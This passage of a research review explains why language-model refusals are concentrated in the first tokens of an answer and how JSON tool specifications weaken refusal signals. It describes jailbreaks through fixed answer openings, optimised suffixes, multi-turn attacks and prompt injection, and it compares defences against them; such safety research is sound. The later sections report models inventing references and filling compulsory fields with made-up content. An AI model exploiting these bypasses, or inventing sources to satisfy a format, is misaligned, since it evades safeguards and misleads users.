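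The two explanations overlap. When training minimises $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct next token, the gradient on that token's score has size $1-p$. If a model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.10 before safety training, the gradient there is 0.90. The tests with base models showed that the rest of the refusal is easy to predict once that word is in place, and a later word with a probability of 0.99 has a gradient of only 0.01. Gradients could therefore be concentrated at the start simply because ordinary refusals leave little to learn after their first words.

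Bach and colleagues tested their account by changing how the model picks tokens. At each step, the software penalises tokens that the base model scores higher than the trained model does, in proportion to the difference. With the first four tokens of the answer fixed, this cut the attack success rate against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 47.5% to 0.2%. Most scores on general benchmarks changed by less than about two points, although one on toxic language fell from 53.3 to 48.6. Running both models at once takes a lot of compute, so the researchers also developed a version that builds the correction into training.

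The result suggests that safety training does affect later positions, but too weakly to change the outcome unless the effect is amplified. It is weaker evidence about gradients, because amplifying the effect should help whatever the cause of the weakness.

### Training on recovery from bad beginnings

If the cause is a gap in the examples, filling it should help. Qi and colleagues did this with 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, the model learned to refuse at the start, as usual. The other half, it saw between 1 and 100 tokens of the harmful answer and learned to refuse from there. For the quiz assistant, such an example would start to name the winning city and switch in mid-sentence to saying that it can't reveal the answer yet. Hardly anyone would write such text naturally. The training minimised

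$$-\alpha \, \mathbb{E}\big[\log P_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\big] \;-\; (1-\alpha)\, \mathbb{E}\big[\log P_\theta(y' \mid x')\big]$$

where $r$ is now the refusal, $h_{\le k}$ the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer, and $x'$ and $y'$ are harmless requests with the model's original answers. The second term discourages the model from changing how it handles ordinary work. The researchers set $\alpha$ to 0.2, which gives that term four times the weight of the first. Like CodeShield, the method teaches a safe response for a situation that ordinary refusal training leaves out.

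In *SafeThinker*, Fang, Luo and colleagues (2026) applied the same method to a newer model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded for each number of fixed tokens.

| Model | 5 tokens | 10 tokens | 20 tokens | 40 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, original | 42.1 | 51.5 | 56.1 | 57.0 |
| with recovery training | 2.8 | 2.9 | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, original | not tested | 81.5 | 78.8 | 68.5 |
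| with recovery training | not tested | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The large effect of so few examples favours the explanation that the original training lacked such examples. The model learned to refuse up to 100 tokens into an answer without any change to the basic training method, so late positions can't be very hard to train. Unexpectedly, longer openings were more effective against the original Llama-2 but less effective against the original Llama-3, perhaps because a longer harmful passage is also easier to recognise as harmful.

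General ability fell only slightly. Llama-2's score for following instructions fell from 51.8 to 49.5, and its scores on five other benchmarks changed by 1.3 points or less. None of these benchmarks measures false refusals, in which a model turns down a harmless request.

Fang and colleagues used the recovery-trained model in a larger system. A small classifier first rates the risk of each request. The system refuses requests that look harmful and sends those that look harmless to the recovery-trained model. For uncertain requests, it compares the original and recovery-trained models at each token, blends their probabilities when they agree and follows the recovery-trained model when they don't. Attacks using fixed openings succeeded 3.3% to 5.5% of the time against the full system, slightly more often than against the recovery-trained model alone. The full system did better against attacks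 that rewrite the prompt, reducing the success rate of one from 6.6% to zero.

Recovery training is less effective against such content-based attacks. One of them appends an optimised string to the prompt. In Qi and colleagues' tests on the 330 instructions, recovery training reduced its success rate from 36.5% to 18.4%. In Princeton University's *Why it's so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots*, Prateek Mittal, one of the researchers, calls deeper training necessary but not sufficient.

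Training in stages can also extend protection to later positions in a response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares it with standard preference training on three models, measuring how strongly each method suppresses the tokens of unsafe answers. Staged training raised average suppression between positions 20 and 100 from 3.3 to 9.0 on the paper's scale, and the models also resisted fixed openings better.

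### Re-reading the model's own safety signal

Recovery training may only move the weak point further into the answer. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested models with openings of up to 2,500 tokens, taken from harmful answers by a GPT model they had trained to misbehave. On one set of requests, an opening of 25 tokens cut refusals from nearly 100% to below 10% for several open-weight models. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted longer openings than those models did, but it refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens.

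Their defence uses the markers that chat software puts around each turn of a conversation. Models learn to refuse right after the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the researchers found that inserting this marker again partway through an answer often makes a model switch to refusing. They built two versions of the defence, neither of which changes the model's parameters.

The first version pauses the answer at intervals, for example every 100 tokens, and copies the conversation. It adds the marker to the copy and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens there. If these contain a refusal, the original answer stops and the user receives the refusal. Otherwise, the software discards the copy and the answer continues.

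The second version needs no extra text. It inserts the marker, and a linear classifier uses the model's internal activations there to classify the answer so far as harmful or harmless. The researchers trained the classifier on samples taken every 25 tokens from about 33,000 harmful and harmless conversations. It was more than 99.5% accurate on conversations held back from training. A classifier that used the activations at the answer's latest ordinary token did consistently worse.

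The next table shows how often Gemma-2-9B refused, or a defence stopped it, after a fixed opening of 500 tokens. The columns give the lowest and highest percentages across four sets of harmful requests.

| Defence | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 1.3 |
| Recovery training | 47.0 | 61.3 |
| Asking the model whether its answer so far is harmful | 95.0 | 99.2 |
| Marker with a short continuation | 79.2 | 93.6 |
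| Marker with a classifier | 99.7 | 100.0 |

Recovery training still helped at five times the greatest depth in Qi and colleagues' examples, but it failed about half the time there. The classifier stayed close to 100% at every depth up to 2,500 tokens on every open-weight model tested. The short continuation's success depended more on how well the developer had trained the model to refuse. On Claude Sonnet 4, it restored refusals to over 95% even after 500 tokens.

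Two features of the test favour the classifier. The researchers counted a model as refusing only if a stock refusal phrase appeared within the next 50 tokens, so they would have missed a later refusal or a harmless change of subject. The classifier's harmful training examples also came from a GPT model broken in the same way as the one that wrote the test openings, so the classifier may have partly learned to recognise that model's style. Style can't be the whole explanation, because the classifier also worked on harmful answers that the target models wrote themselves under content-based attacks. It reduced the average success of four such attacks on Gemma-2-9B from over 50% to 2%.

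On XSTest, a set of harmless requests that contain alarming words, the classifier flagged 0.4% of cases, the short continuation flagged 6.2%, and asking the model about its own answer flagged 20.6%. These figures count only what each check flagged. Users would still encounter Gemma's own refusals, which occurred on 14.0% of the same requests without any defence. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues write that recovery training often raised false refusal rates to 10% or more, although they list 12.8% for Gemma, slightly below the original model's rate.

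The classifier takes about 25 milliseconds per check however long the answer is, whereas a separate safety model took nearly 500 milliseconds for an answer of 10,000 tokens. Some harmful text may still reach the user before a check catches it.

Given these results, "shallow" should describe the models' tendency to refuse rather than their internal representation of harm. Well into a harmful answer, the models' activations still distinguished it from a harmless one, and did so more clearly as the answer went on, but the models did not tend to act on the difference. Their training had tied refusal to the start of a turn, and the marker recreates that situation in the middle of an answer.

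### Making the decision explicit

If the first tokens largely determine what follows, a developer can also train the model to use them to decide deliberately whether to comply. *ShallowDefend* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to begin every answer by assessing what the user really wants and whether helping could cause harm. The model then writes its decision to comply or refuse, followed by the reply. Because the decision is a fixed word, a simple rule can check it. During training, the model earns a reward if it chooses "refuse" in a conversation built from a harmful request or "comply" in a harmless one, and also writes a reply.

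The method targets attacks that spread a harmful request over several messages, so that a compliant opening seems natural by the last one. Across five sets of such attacks, the average share of safe responses rose from 59.9% to 90.4% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 46.1% to 93.4% for Qwen3-8B. The new format alone raised the share to 66.3% for Llama, so most of Llama's gain came from the training. For Qwen, the format alone raised it to 71.8%.

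False refusals, in which a model turns down a legitimate question on a sensitive subject, rose sharply. On XSTest they went from 10.0% to 20.4% for Llama and from 7.2% to 26.4% for Qwen. On XSB, another test for false refusals, they went from 30.0% to 54.4% for Llama and from 15.6% to 56.8% for Qwen. In a variant that used another model as judge and also allowed a safe redirection, Qwen's false refusals were lower, at 16.8% on XSTest and 42.6% on XSB, but its safety was also lower, at 87.6%.

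The written decision strongly influenced the reply. Even before training, forcing the model to write "refuse" produced a safe reply every time. This influence also limits the defence against fixed openings, because anyone who can write the beginning of the answer could presumably write the assessment and the decision too. The defence therefore suits services where users control only their own messages.

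### The withdrawal of prefill

A company that hosts its own models can remove the feature that lets customers write the beginning of an answer, as Anthropic did from Claude 4.6 onward. Qi and colleagues had warned in the 2024 version of their paper that attackers could exploit it.

Anthropic's stated reason is that its models are now capable enough, and follow instructions well enough, that most uses no longer need a fixed opening. Its guide does not mention attacks. The guide advises developers who used a fixed opening to get JSON to use an enforced schema instead, and those who wanted to skip an introduction to ask for that in the system prompt. For those who wanted to avoid unnecessary refusals, it says that Claude is now much better at judging when to refuse and that a clear request should be enough.

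To resume an interrupted answer, a developer should quote its last words in a new user message and ask Claude to continue. Under the shallow-alignment view, this matters because the quoted words become part of the prompt and Claude is at the start of a new answer, where refusal training is strongest.

Anthropic's *Create a Message*, a reference page for developers, describes one narrow exception that remains. A customer whose request was refused partway through can retry it on another model, with the partial answer as a fixed opening. The customer needs a token from the refused response and must use it within five minutes. The customer can add only the text that the first model had already produced, and so can't choose the words.

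The withdrawal stops customers from writing a whole agreeable sentence to open an answer, but they can still control the first token by enforcing a schema.

Nobody can stop users from fixing the opening of an open-weight model's response, because that restriction works only when users reach the model through a company's server. Struppek and colleagues note that people who run a model on their own computers can also switch off the input and output filters that hosted services rely on. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues concede that their own defence can be switched off in the same way.

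Recovery training stays with the model wherever it is run, because it changes the parameters. But users can weaken it by training the model further, even by accident. When Zhang, Estornell and colleagues fine-tuned a recovery-trained Gemma model on harmless instructions for 50 steps, its refusal rate after a 100-token opening fell from 90% to 10%.

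## The view that structured formatting weakens the model's refusal signal

A model sometimes carries out a harmful request even when it can refuse in plain words and write its own opening. One explanation is that structured text in the prompt, such as JSON, acts as a cue to carry out a task. On this view, reading this text changes the model's internal state, so a refusal is already less likely when the model begins its answer.

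Suppose the quiz website gives its assistant a tool for looking up answers and describes the tool in JSON. The assistant can still refuse to reveal an answer before the closing date. But if such descriptions were nearly always followed by a tool call in its training, seeing one may make a call more likely. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025) found that models refused less on four benchmarks once they could retrieve outside information. It suggested a similar explanation, that structured instructions such as "search the web" guide a model towards doing the task instead of assessing it.

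### Measuring the refusal signal

As a model reads, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every token, called activations. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each of 13 open-weight chat models. They averaged the activations for each group and subtracted one average from the other:

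$$r = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x \in H} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} h(x)$$

Here $H$ is the set of harmful requests, $B$ is the set of harmless ones, and $h(x)$ is the activations at a chosen layer after the model has read request $x$ but before it writes anything. The result $r$ is the refusal direction. Adding it to the activations made models refuse harmless requests (one Gemma model declined to list the health benefits of yoga), and removing it made them refuse harmful requests less often, so the direction influences refusal and is not merely correlated with it.

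A request's refusal score is the distance its activations reach along this direction:

$$s(x) = \frac{h(x) \cdot r}{\lVert r \rVert}$$

Researchers use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well the scores separate harmful requests from harmless ones. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means chance. If three harmful requests score 5, 4 and 2, and three harmless ones score 3, 1 and 0, the harmful request scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.89.

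The AUROC depends only on the ranking of the scores, so it would still be 0.89 if a tool description lowered all six scores by 2. But a model that refused every request scoring above 3.5 would go from refusing two of the harmful requests to refusing none.

### From chatbot to agent

An agent is a model that can act through tools, for example by sending messages or querying a database. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Specifications Matter*, studied why models refuse less as agents than as chatbots. They took 400 harmful requests from a dataset of tool-use scenarios and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 turn each into a harmless request with as few changes as possible. They checked the rewrites by hand, then computed refusal directions from 70% of the pairs and tested those directions on the rest.

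Llama 3.1 8B refused 58% of the harmful requests as a chatbot and 3% as an agent. The AUROC of the direction computed from chatbot prompts fell from 0.927 on chatbot prompts to 0.740 on agent prompts. A direction computed from agent prompts reached 0.834 on agent prompts. About half of the drop therefore came from a change in the direction that best separates the requests, and the other half from poorer separation.

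The researchers then built up the agent's prompt one part at a time, always scoring requests along the chatbot direction. They added the tool specifications last, which give each tool's name, purpose and arguments, usually in JSON. The table shows the AUROC for three models.

| Prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 0.927 | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| plus a description of the agent's role | 0.933 | 0.894 | 0.916 |
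| plus instructions for using tools | 0.891 | 0.863 | 0.885 |
| plus tool specifications (full agent prompt) | 0.740 | 0.786 | 0.815 |
| Full prompt, specifications as plain text | 0.885 | 0.845 | 0.898 |
| Full prompt, specifications in nonsense words | 0.776 | 0.770 | 0.827 |
| Chatbot, padded to the agent prompt's length | 0.916 | 0.867 | 0.904 |

Adding the specifications caused the largest drop in every model, about 0.10 on average. Pan and colleagues report an average of 0.136, but they measure from the chatbot prompt, so their figure includes the smaller effect of the tool-use instructions.

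Agent prompts are also longer, and length alone might affect the activations. To check, the researchers padded the chatbot prompt with harmless role descriptions. This lowered the AUROC by only 0.011 for Llama and 0.017 for Mistral, but by 0.034 for Qwen, nearly a third of that model's total drop.

### Structure and meaning

The plain-text specifications kept each tool's name, purpose and arguments but dropped the JSON syntax, nesting, data types and required-field markers. A weather tool, for instance, was written as its name with "city" and "unit" in brackets, followed by a short line explaining each. Using this format brought the AUROC back to roughly its level before tool specifications were added.

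In the opposite test, Pan and colleagues kept the JSON structure and replaced the words with pronounceable nonsense of about the same length. The AUROC barely improved for Llama and Mistral and fell slightly for Qwen, so the structure caused most of the weakening in the refusal signal. It is less clear which feature of the structure matters, because the plain-text version removed several at once. The researchers suggest that training on tool use links this kind of text with taking action, but they did not test that.

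The researchers subtracted Llama's activations for the plain-text version from those for the JSON version and averaged the differences. For harmful requests, this average shift pointed away from the refusal direction at every layer. For harmless requests, it pointed away in the early layers but towards refusal in the later ones. With the JSON structure, harmful and harmless requests also remained closer together at the first token of the answer, mainly because the harmful ones had lower refusal scores.

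The researchers then tested whether the shift causes compliance. They left the JSON prompt unchanged and subtracted the shift for harmful requests from the activations at one layer as Llama wrote each token. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that led to each outcome.

| Strength of the subtraction | Harmful tool call | Unusable output | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.0 | 0.0 | 5.0 |
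| 4 | 45.0 | 7.5 | 47.5 |
| 8 | 2.5 | 77.5 | 20.0 |
| 12 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |

At strength 4, refusals rose more than ninefold with the prompt unchanged, which is good evidence that the shift contributes to compliance. Subtracting a random direction of the same size would have been a useful control, since almost any disturbance might spoil a tool call, but a random disturbance would be much less likely to produce coherent refusals. At higher strengths, harmful calls disappeared mostly because the model stopped producing usable text.

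### SafeKeep

SafeKeep, the safeguard that Pan and colleagues propose, separates the safety decision from tool use. The model first receives the request, the agent's instructions and the plain-text specifications, and answers yes or no to whether carrying out the request would be unsafe. If the answer is no, the request goes to the ordinary agent with the JSON specifications, which the software needs for tool calls. If the answer is yes, SafeKeep blocks the tools and uses a fixed opening as a defence, starting the reply with a short apology that the model continues. SafeKeep needs no further training or access to activations, so it also works with commercial models.

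On AgentHarm, a benchmark with 176 harmful requests and 176 similar harmless ones, adding a judge that saw plain text raised the average refusal rate for harmful requests across four models from 23.8% to 70.6%. When the judge saw the JSON specifications instead, the rate reached only 45.0%, so the extra judgement helped by itself and using plain text increased refusals further.

Overall accuracy, which counts harmful and harmless requests equally, rose from 60.9% to 79.6%. But if handling a harmful request correctly means refusing it, the share of harmless requests handled correctly, calculated from the accuracy figures, fell from about 98% to 89%. The table gives the percentages for each model, with the harmless figures calculated the same way.

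| Model | Harmful refused: no safeguard | JSON judge | SafeKeep | Harmless handled: no safeguard | JSON judge | SafeKeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.0 | 6.2 | 72.2 | 99 | 100 | 86 |
| Qwen3 8B | 11.3 | 36.9 | 73.3 | 98 | 97 | 94 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 40.3 | 70.5 | 79.5 | 100 | 86 | 87 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.6 | 66.4 | 57.4 | 94 | 57 | 87 |

Switching the judge from JSON to plain text raised refusals by a large margin for Llama and by nine points for Gemini, but lowered them for GPT-5.4 mini. The GPT-5.4 mini result is not a clear counterexample, because the model still told harmful and harmless requests apart better with plain text. It caught somewhat fewer harmful requests but made far fewer mistakes on harmless ones, where the JSON judge had failed over 40% of the time.

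SafeKeep also helped against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a document or tool result. The average attack success rate fell from 25.6% to 2.5%. GPT-5.4 mini had resisted all of these attacks without SafeKeep.

### A weaker signal or a higher threshold

*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) offers a different account of the same drop in refusals. The study tested eight open-weight models with 8 to 70 billion parameters on harmful requests from AgentHarm. Telling a model that it was an agent made little difference. Showing it the tool specifications lowered refusals in all eight models, even when the prompt asked for an answer in ordinary prose, and telling it to call a tool lowered them further. Llama 3.1 8B refused 94.1% of requests in conversation, 39.5% with the tools visible and 9.6%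 when told to use them. Gemma 4 12B's refusal rate fell much less, from 93.5% to 85.0% and then 78.0%.

Directions computed from conversation still separated harmful requests from harmless ones on prompts with tools, with an AUROC of 0.758 to 0.913. For Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC fell from 0.947 in conversation to 0.809 with tools, a drop close to the one Pan and colleagues measured. But when Rodríguez and colleagues compared requests with similar scores, the models refused much less often with tools, especially when the score indicated milder harm. In the example with six scores, this is like raising the refusal threshold from 3.5 to 5.5 while leaving the scores unchanged.

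The two accounts differ less than their wording suggests, partly because researchers use "refusal direction" for different things. Pan and colleagues compute theirs by contrasting harmful requests with harmless ones. Rodríguez and colleagues call that a harm direction, and compute a refusal direction by contrasting harmful requests that the model refused with those it carried out. They found the two directions similar wherever they could compute both. A model might therefore lose some of the separation and also need a higher score before it refuses. The threshold probably matters more for Llama, whose refusals nearly vanished while most of the separation survived. The activation tests behind Any-Depth Alignment similarly found that harm was still detectable in models' activations as they continued harmful answers.

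Restoring the refusal signal should restore refusals if a weak signal is the whole problem. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested this on five open-weight models, using matched requests in finance, healthcare, education and law. When tools were available, 10% to 52% of the harmful requests that a model refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call. The signal was weaker with tools in four of the five models, and a weaker signal predicted unsafe calls in all five (AUROC 0.76 to 0.86).

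The researchers then reset the signal for each request to its level in chat. This prevented 90% of unsafe calls in Gemma 3 27B but only 13% to 34% in the other four models. In most of the prevented cases, the model made no call, and 80% to 96% of the calls the models still made were unsafe. The signal seems to affect whether a model acts more than how safely it acts. Gupta and colleagues also changed the wording of the requests to mention tools, so their results do not isolate the effect of structure.

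A single direction may also be too simple a measure of refusal. In chat, removing it made Qwen3 14B and Gemma 3 27B refuse more, the opposite of what Arditi and colleagues had found in other models. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found regions of up to five dimensions whose directions control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found distinct directions for 11 types of refusal, such as those on safety grounds and those for lack of ability. Steering along any of them still produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. A drop along one direction is therefore a warning sign, but it can't show how much of a model's tendency to refuse remains.

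### Formats imposed on the answer

The tool specifications were part of the models' input. The view can explain attacks through output constraints only if it also holds when the format applies to the answer.

In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) tested this with multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. They selected questions that Llama 3.1 8B usually refused when it could answer freely, then gave it each question with four answer options. Without further instructions, the probability that the answer would begin with "I", the first word of nearly all Llama's refusals, was about 0.5. An instruction to reply with a single letter cut that probability to about 0.05. Saying only that the question was multiple choice had far less effect, although Chen and colleagues had found that listing harmful options could be enough to weaken refusal.

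A low probability for "I" is weak evidence about the model's internal state, because any model that follows the instruction will avoid starting a sentence. The activations are more informative, so the researchers measured the activations' cosine similarity to the refusal direction, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. For questions that Llama usually refused, the similarity was 0.11 to 0.12 in the open form and about 0.036 in the multiple-choice form, close to the 0.03 for harmless requests. The difference was only faint in Qwen3 8B.

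The researchers also switched off the ten attention heads (parts of a model that carry information between tokens) that contributed most to Llama's choice of letter. The probability of "I" rose from below 0.01 to 0.05, while switching off random heads had little effect. Choosing a letter therefore competes somewhat with refusing, but switching off these heads restored only a small part of the refusals in Llama and none in Qwen.

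### Answer quality on harmless tasks

A required format can also change a model's answers to harmless questions. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested six open-weight models on problems in mathematics, science and logic. Asking for JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX in the prompt lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing the format with software that blocked tokens lowered it by another 1.6. Most of the loss therefore came from the request alone. This fits the idea that a stated format changes how a model approaches a task, though it is not direct evidence about refusal. Letting the model answer freely and then reformat its answer recovered most of the loss.

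Most of the newer commercial models in the study did not have this problem. Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano did slightly better on average when the prompt asked for a format. But GPT-5.4 nano's accuracy fell by an average of 15.9 points when the software enforced the format, almost entirely because of formats other than JSON.

Longer schemas may impair models more. In *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), GPT-4o mini scored 51% on hard mathematics problems when it only had to produce valid JSON. This was nine points below its free-text score, but the difference was not statistically significant. With a 1,774-character schema in the prompt, it scored 34%.

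Training also makes a difference. In *The Hidden Cost of Structure*, Schall and de Melo (2025) compared how base models and their instruction-tuned versions answered questions about a passage, either freely or in enforced JSON. The table gives the percentage of replies that contained the correct answer.

| Model family | Base, free | Base, enforced | Tuned, free | Tuned, enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
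| Llama 3 8B | 42.5 | 59.6 | 75.1 | 72.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 64.7 | 71.5 | 81.1 | 73.7 |
| DeepSeek | 75.9 | 53.3 | 68.2 | 56.9 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 75.4 | 58.1 | 67.6 | 57.2 |
| OLMo 7B | 72.0 | 38.0 | 59.4 | 50.6 |

Schall and de Melo conclude that base models often benefit from enforcement, but only two of the five did here, and the other three lost 17 to 34 points. The tuned versions of those five models all lost accuracy, by 2 to 11 points. Phi-3, tested only in its tuned version, also lost accuracy. The scoring may exaggerate the losses, because a longer free-text reply has more chances to include the right phrase. Enforcement usually had less effect on questions where the model selected an answer.

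The researchers attribute the losses to lower confidence, because enforcing a format blocks the phrases a model would normally begin with. They found that the first token of enforced answers had a lower probability, but they looked only at questions the model got right in free text and wrong in JSON. Low confidence would be expected in these failures whatever their cause.

Base models also depended heavily on the prompt matching the enforced format. When the software enforced JSON but the prompt did not ask for it, the Mistral base model's score fell from 71.5% to 4.6%, while the tuned version's fell only from 73.7% to 70.9%. This agrees with Nguyen and colleagues, who traced most apparent losses from enforcement to differences in the prompt or expected format. They also found that a constraint can help when it carries information about the answer. When the task was to join the last letters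 of four names, restricting the answer to exactly four letters corrected some wrong answers.

*The Constraint Tax* (2026) warns that, for models with fewer than three billion parameters, following a rigid schema can take up a substantial part of the model's capacity. The model may then give a wrong answer in a valid format, which a program that checks only the format will accept.

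## Why required citations lead to invented references

A made-up reference can satisfy every format rule. It may have authors, a title, a journal, a year and a DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers register for a work. A program that checks only for those parts will accept the reference even if the work doesn't exist. If a prompt requires five references, or a schema has a compulsory DOI field, the model must produce text in that format to comply, whether or not it can identify a suitable work.

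Models easily learn the format of a reference because nearly every reference follows it, but the details of a particular work may appear only a few times in their training data. Suppose a DOI ends in eight digits. A model that remembers the article might give each correct digit a probability of 0.99, and would then get all eight right 92% of the time. If it were guessing, it might give each correct digit a probability of only 0.3, and would get all eight right about once in 15,000 attempts. It would write eight digits in either case, so the guess would look as precise as the remembered DOI.

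### A compulsory field and an optional one

Imagine that a local history society wants a list of works about its lighthouse and can choose between two schemas.

| Part of the schema | Compulsory version | Optional version |
|---|---|---|
| List of works | exactly five | none to five |
| Title of each work | text | text |
| DOI of each work | text in the form of a DOI | text in the form of a DOI, or null |
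| Comment on the list | no such field | text |

The model can correctly cite two suitable works, a journal article and an old book that never received a DOI. With the optional version, it can list both, enter null for the book's DOI and comment that it has no others to cite. With the compulsory version, it has to supply three more works and an identifier for the book. Both rules need to change. If the DOI could be null but the list still needed five works, the model would still have to supply three more. If the list could be short but every work needed a DOI, it would have to leave out the book or invent an identifier.

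Software that enforces the schema can guarantee that the field looks like a DOI, but it doesn't check whether the DOI is registered. A developer could limit the field to identifiers from a database search. The model could then no longer cite a nonexistent work, though it could still pick an unsuitable one.

*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) compared required and optional fields directly, though not for references. Usman gave thirteen models a social media post with 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but without the text of any reply, and asked them to describe what people were saying. The models answered in prose, in JSON that allowed "insufficient evidence" or null in every field, or in JSON that required a value. The table shows the percentage of answers that contained invented content.

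| Model | Prose | JSON, optional | JSON, compulsory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 0 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 9 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 | 90 | 90 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55 | 58 | 0 |
| Nine open-weight models | 65–100 | 60–100 | 100 |

GPT-5.5 invented an answer only when the schema left it no alternative, as the lighthouse example would suggest. Haiku scored zero because it refused to fill in the compulsory schema in all 40 trials, and Opus refused in 39 of 53. They could refuse because the prompt stated the schema but nothing enforced it. An AI judge scored the prose answers and a program scored the JSON, so small differences between the columns mean little, but the difference in scoring can't explain a jump from 2% to 100%.

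The open-weight models mostly ignored the option to decline. Usman then enforced the optional schema on five of them, so that the software always permitted the value for insufficient evidence. In 200 trials, the models never used that value in the three fields that described the replies. They used it 12 times in a fourth field, which asked how controversial the post was. An optional field therefore helps only if the model has learned to leave it empty.

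The type of field also mattered. In a second test, GPT-5.5 read 20 customer support tickets for calls that nobody had transcribed. It picked a mood for the customer from a fixed list every time, but in the required quotation field, which accepted any text, it wrote that no quotation was available. By the same logic, a DOI field that accepts any text should be safer than one that accepts only text in DOI format.

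Models may also need an explicit reminder that an empty answer is acceptable. In *Depth and Autonomy* (2025), a model had to list between 0 and 10 pieces of evidence that did not exist. It invented an average of 5.3 per run over 50 runs, even though it could have listed none. When the prompt included a phrase for abstaining, the model listed none in all 50 runs.

### The deployment-constraints study

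In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (March 2026), Zhao, Tang and Qian measured how several common demands affect the references that language models give. They wrote 144 questions, each about the evidence for a claim, spread evenly over six areas from medicine to the humanities. Four models answered each question with a paragraph and a structured list of references, without a search tool.

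The basic prompt asked for five references. A second version restricted them to a range of years, typically the most recent five. A third asked for a literature survey organised by approach, with eight references. A fourth told the model not to claim access to memorised training documents, as some commercial writing tools do, and a fifth combined all these demands. The prompts produced 17,443 references, which the researchers looked up in two databases, Crossref and Semantic Scholar. The table shows the percentage they could verify.

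| Model | Basic | Date window | Survey | Non-disclosure | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 38.1 | 11.9 | 47.5 | 34.9 | 10.6 |
| GPT-4o | 23.5 | 1.9 | 20.3 | 17.5 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.8 | 1.1 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 9.0 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 7.8 | 0.1 |

No model reached 50% in any condition. GPT-4o and the two open-weight models date from 2024, so the size of these figures is weak evidence of how today's best models would perform.

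The date window did more damage than any other single demand, although the models almost always obeyed it. Only 1.5% of Claude Sonnet's references fell outside the window, and no model exceeded 2.6%. A model can follow a rule about dates by writing a suitable year, without remembering a real work from that period, so a program that checked only the years would have approved nearly all of these references.

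The date window also restricts content, because it excludes older works that may be well represented in the model's training data. Recent works have had less time to appear there, so the drop may show mainly that the models had less to draw on. Still, the models met the required form without the substance, supplying about five references even when almost none could be found.

At 38% per reference, a list of five is very unlikely to be entirely real. If each reference is independent of the others, the probability is

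$$0.38^5 \approx 0.008,$$

or about 0.8%. For eight references at Claude Sonnet's better survey rate of 47.5%, it is only about 0.3%.

Independence is an approximation, because references in the same list share a topic. If a model were right 66% of the time on half of all topics and 10% of the time on the other half, its average would still be 38%, but about 6% of its lists would be entirely real. Claude Sonnet's lists did vary in this way: in the basic condition, the middle half had 20% to 60% of their references verified. A model may also list the works it knows best first. This would lower the chance that a list is entirely real, because that chance falls when the same average accuracy is spread unevenly over the positions.

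These results do not show that requiring references causes models to invent them, because every condition required references and none offered a way to decline. Asking for more references also did not always lower the verified share. The survey condition asked for three more than the basic prompt, yet Claude Sonnet's verified share rose by nine points, perhaps because organising the literature by approach led it to cite well-known works. GPT-4o's share barely changed, and those of the open-weight models fell.

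### The number and style of references

In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) asked nine open-weight models to list 5, 10 or 15 references on each of 50 computer science topics. Every list used the same JSON schema, with fields for title, authors, venue, year and DOI. The models produced 108,000 references in all, and accuracy fell for all nine as the lists got longer. Mistral Small gave a correct title for 52.7% of references in lists of five, 42.5% in lists of ten and 34.1% in lists of fifteen. Qwen2.5-32B lost less than six percentage points.

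The first two references in a list were the most accurate, which is consistent with models running out of works they can reproduce accurately but continuing the list. A longer list may therefore contain more real works but also a larger share of false ones. At Mistral's rates, a list of five has about 2.6 correct titles and a list of fifteen has about 5.1.

Models rarely avoid inventing references by supplying fewer than required. In *Predictable Confabulations* (2026), 38 models had to supply exactly ten references on each of 24 topics. They supplied 8,913 of the 9,120 requested, and only one model refused, on one topic. The smallest models accounted for most of the shortfall.

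Citation style made no measurable difference to error rates in Chen, Quan and colleagues' tests of eight styles, including APA and Chicago. The error rate for any given field varied by less than four points between styles. But the schema had the same five fields in every style, so changing the style changed little about the required output. The researchers also did not compare compulsory fields with optional ones. Accuracy varied far more between fields than between styles. In lists of fifteen references, no model named the authors correctly more than 14% of the time, while the share of correct DOIs ranged from 6% to 54%.

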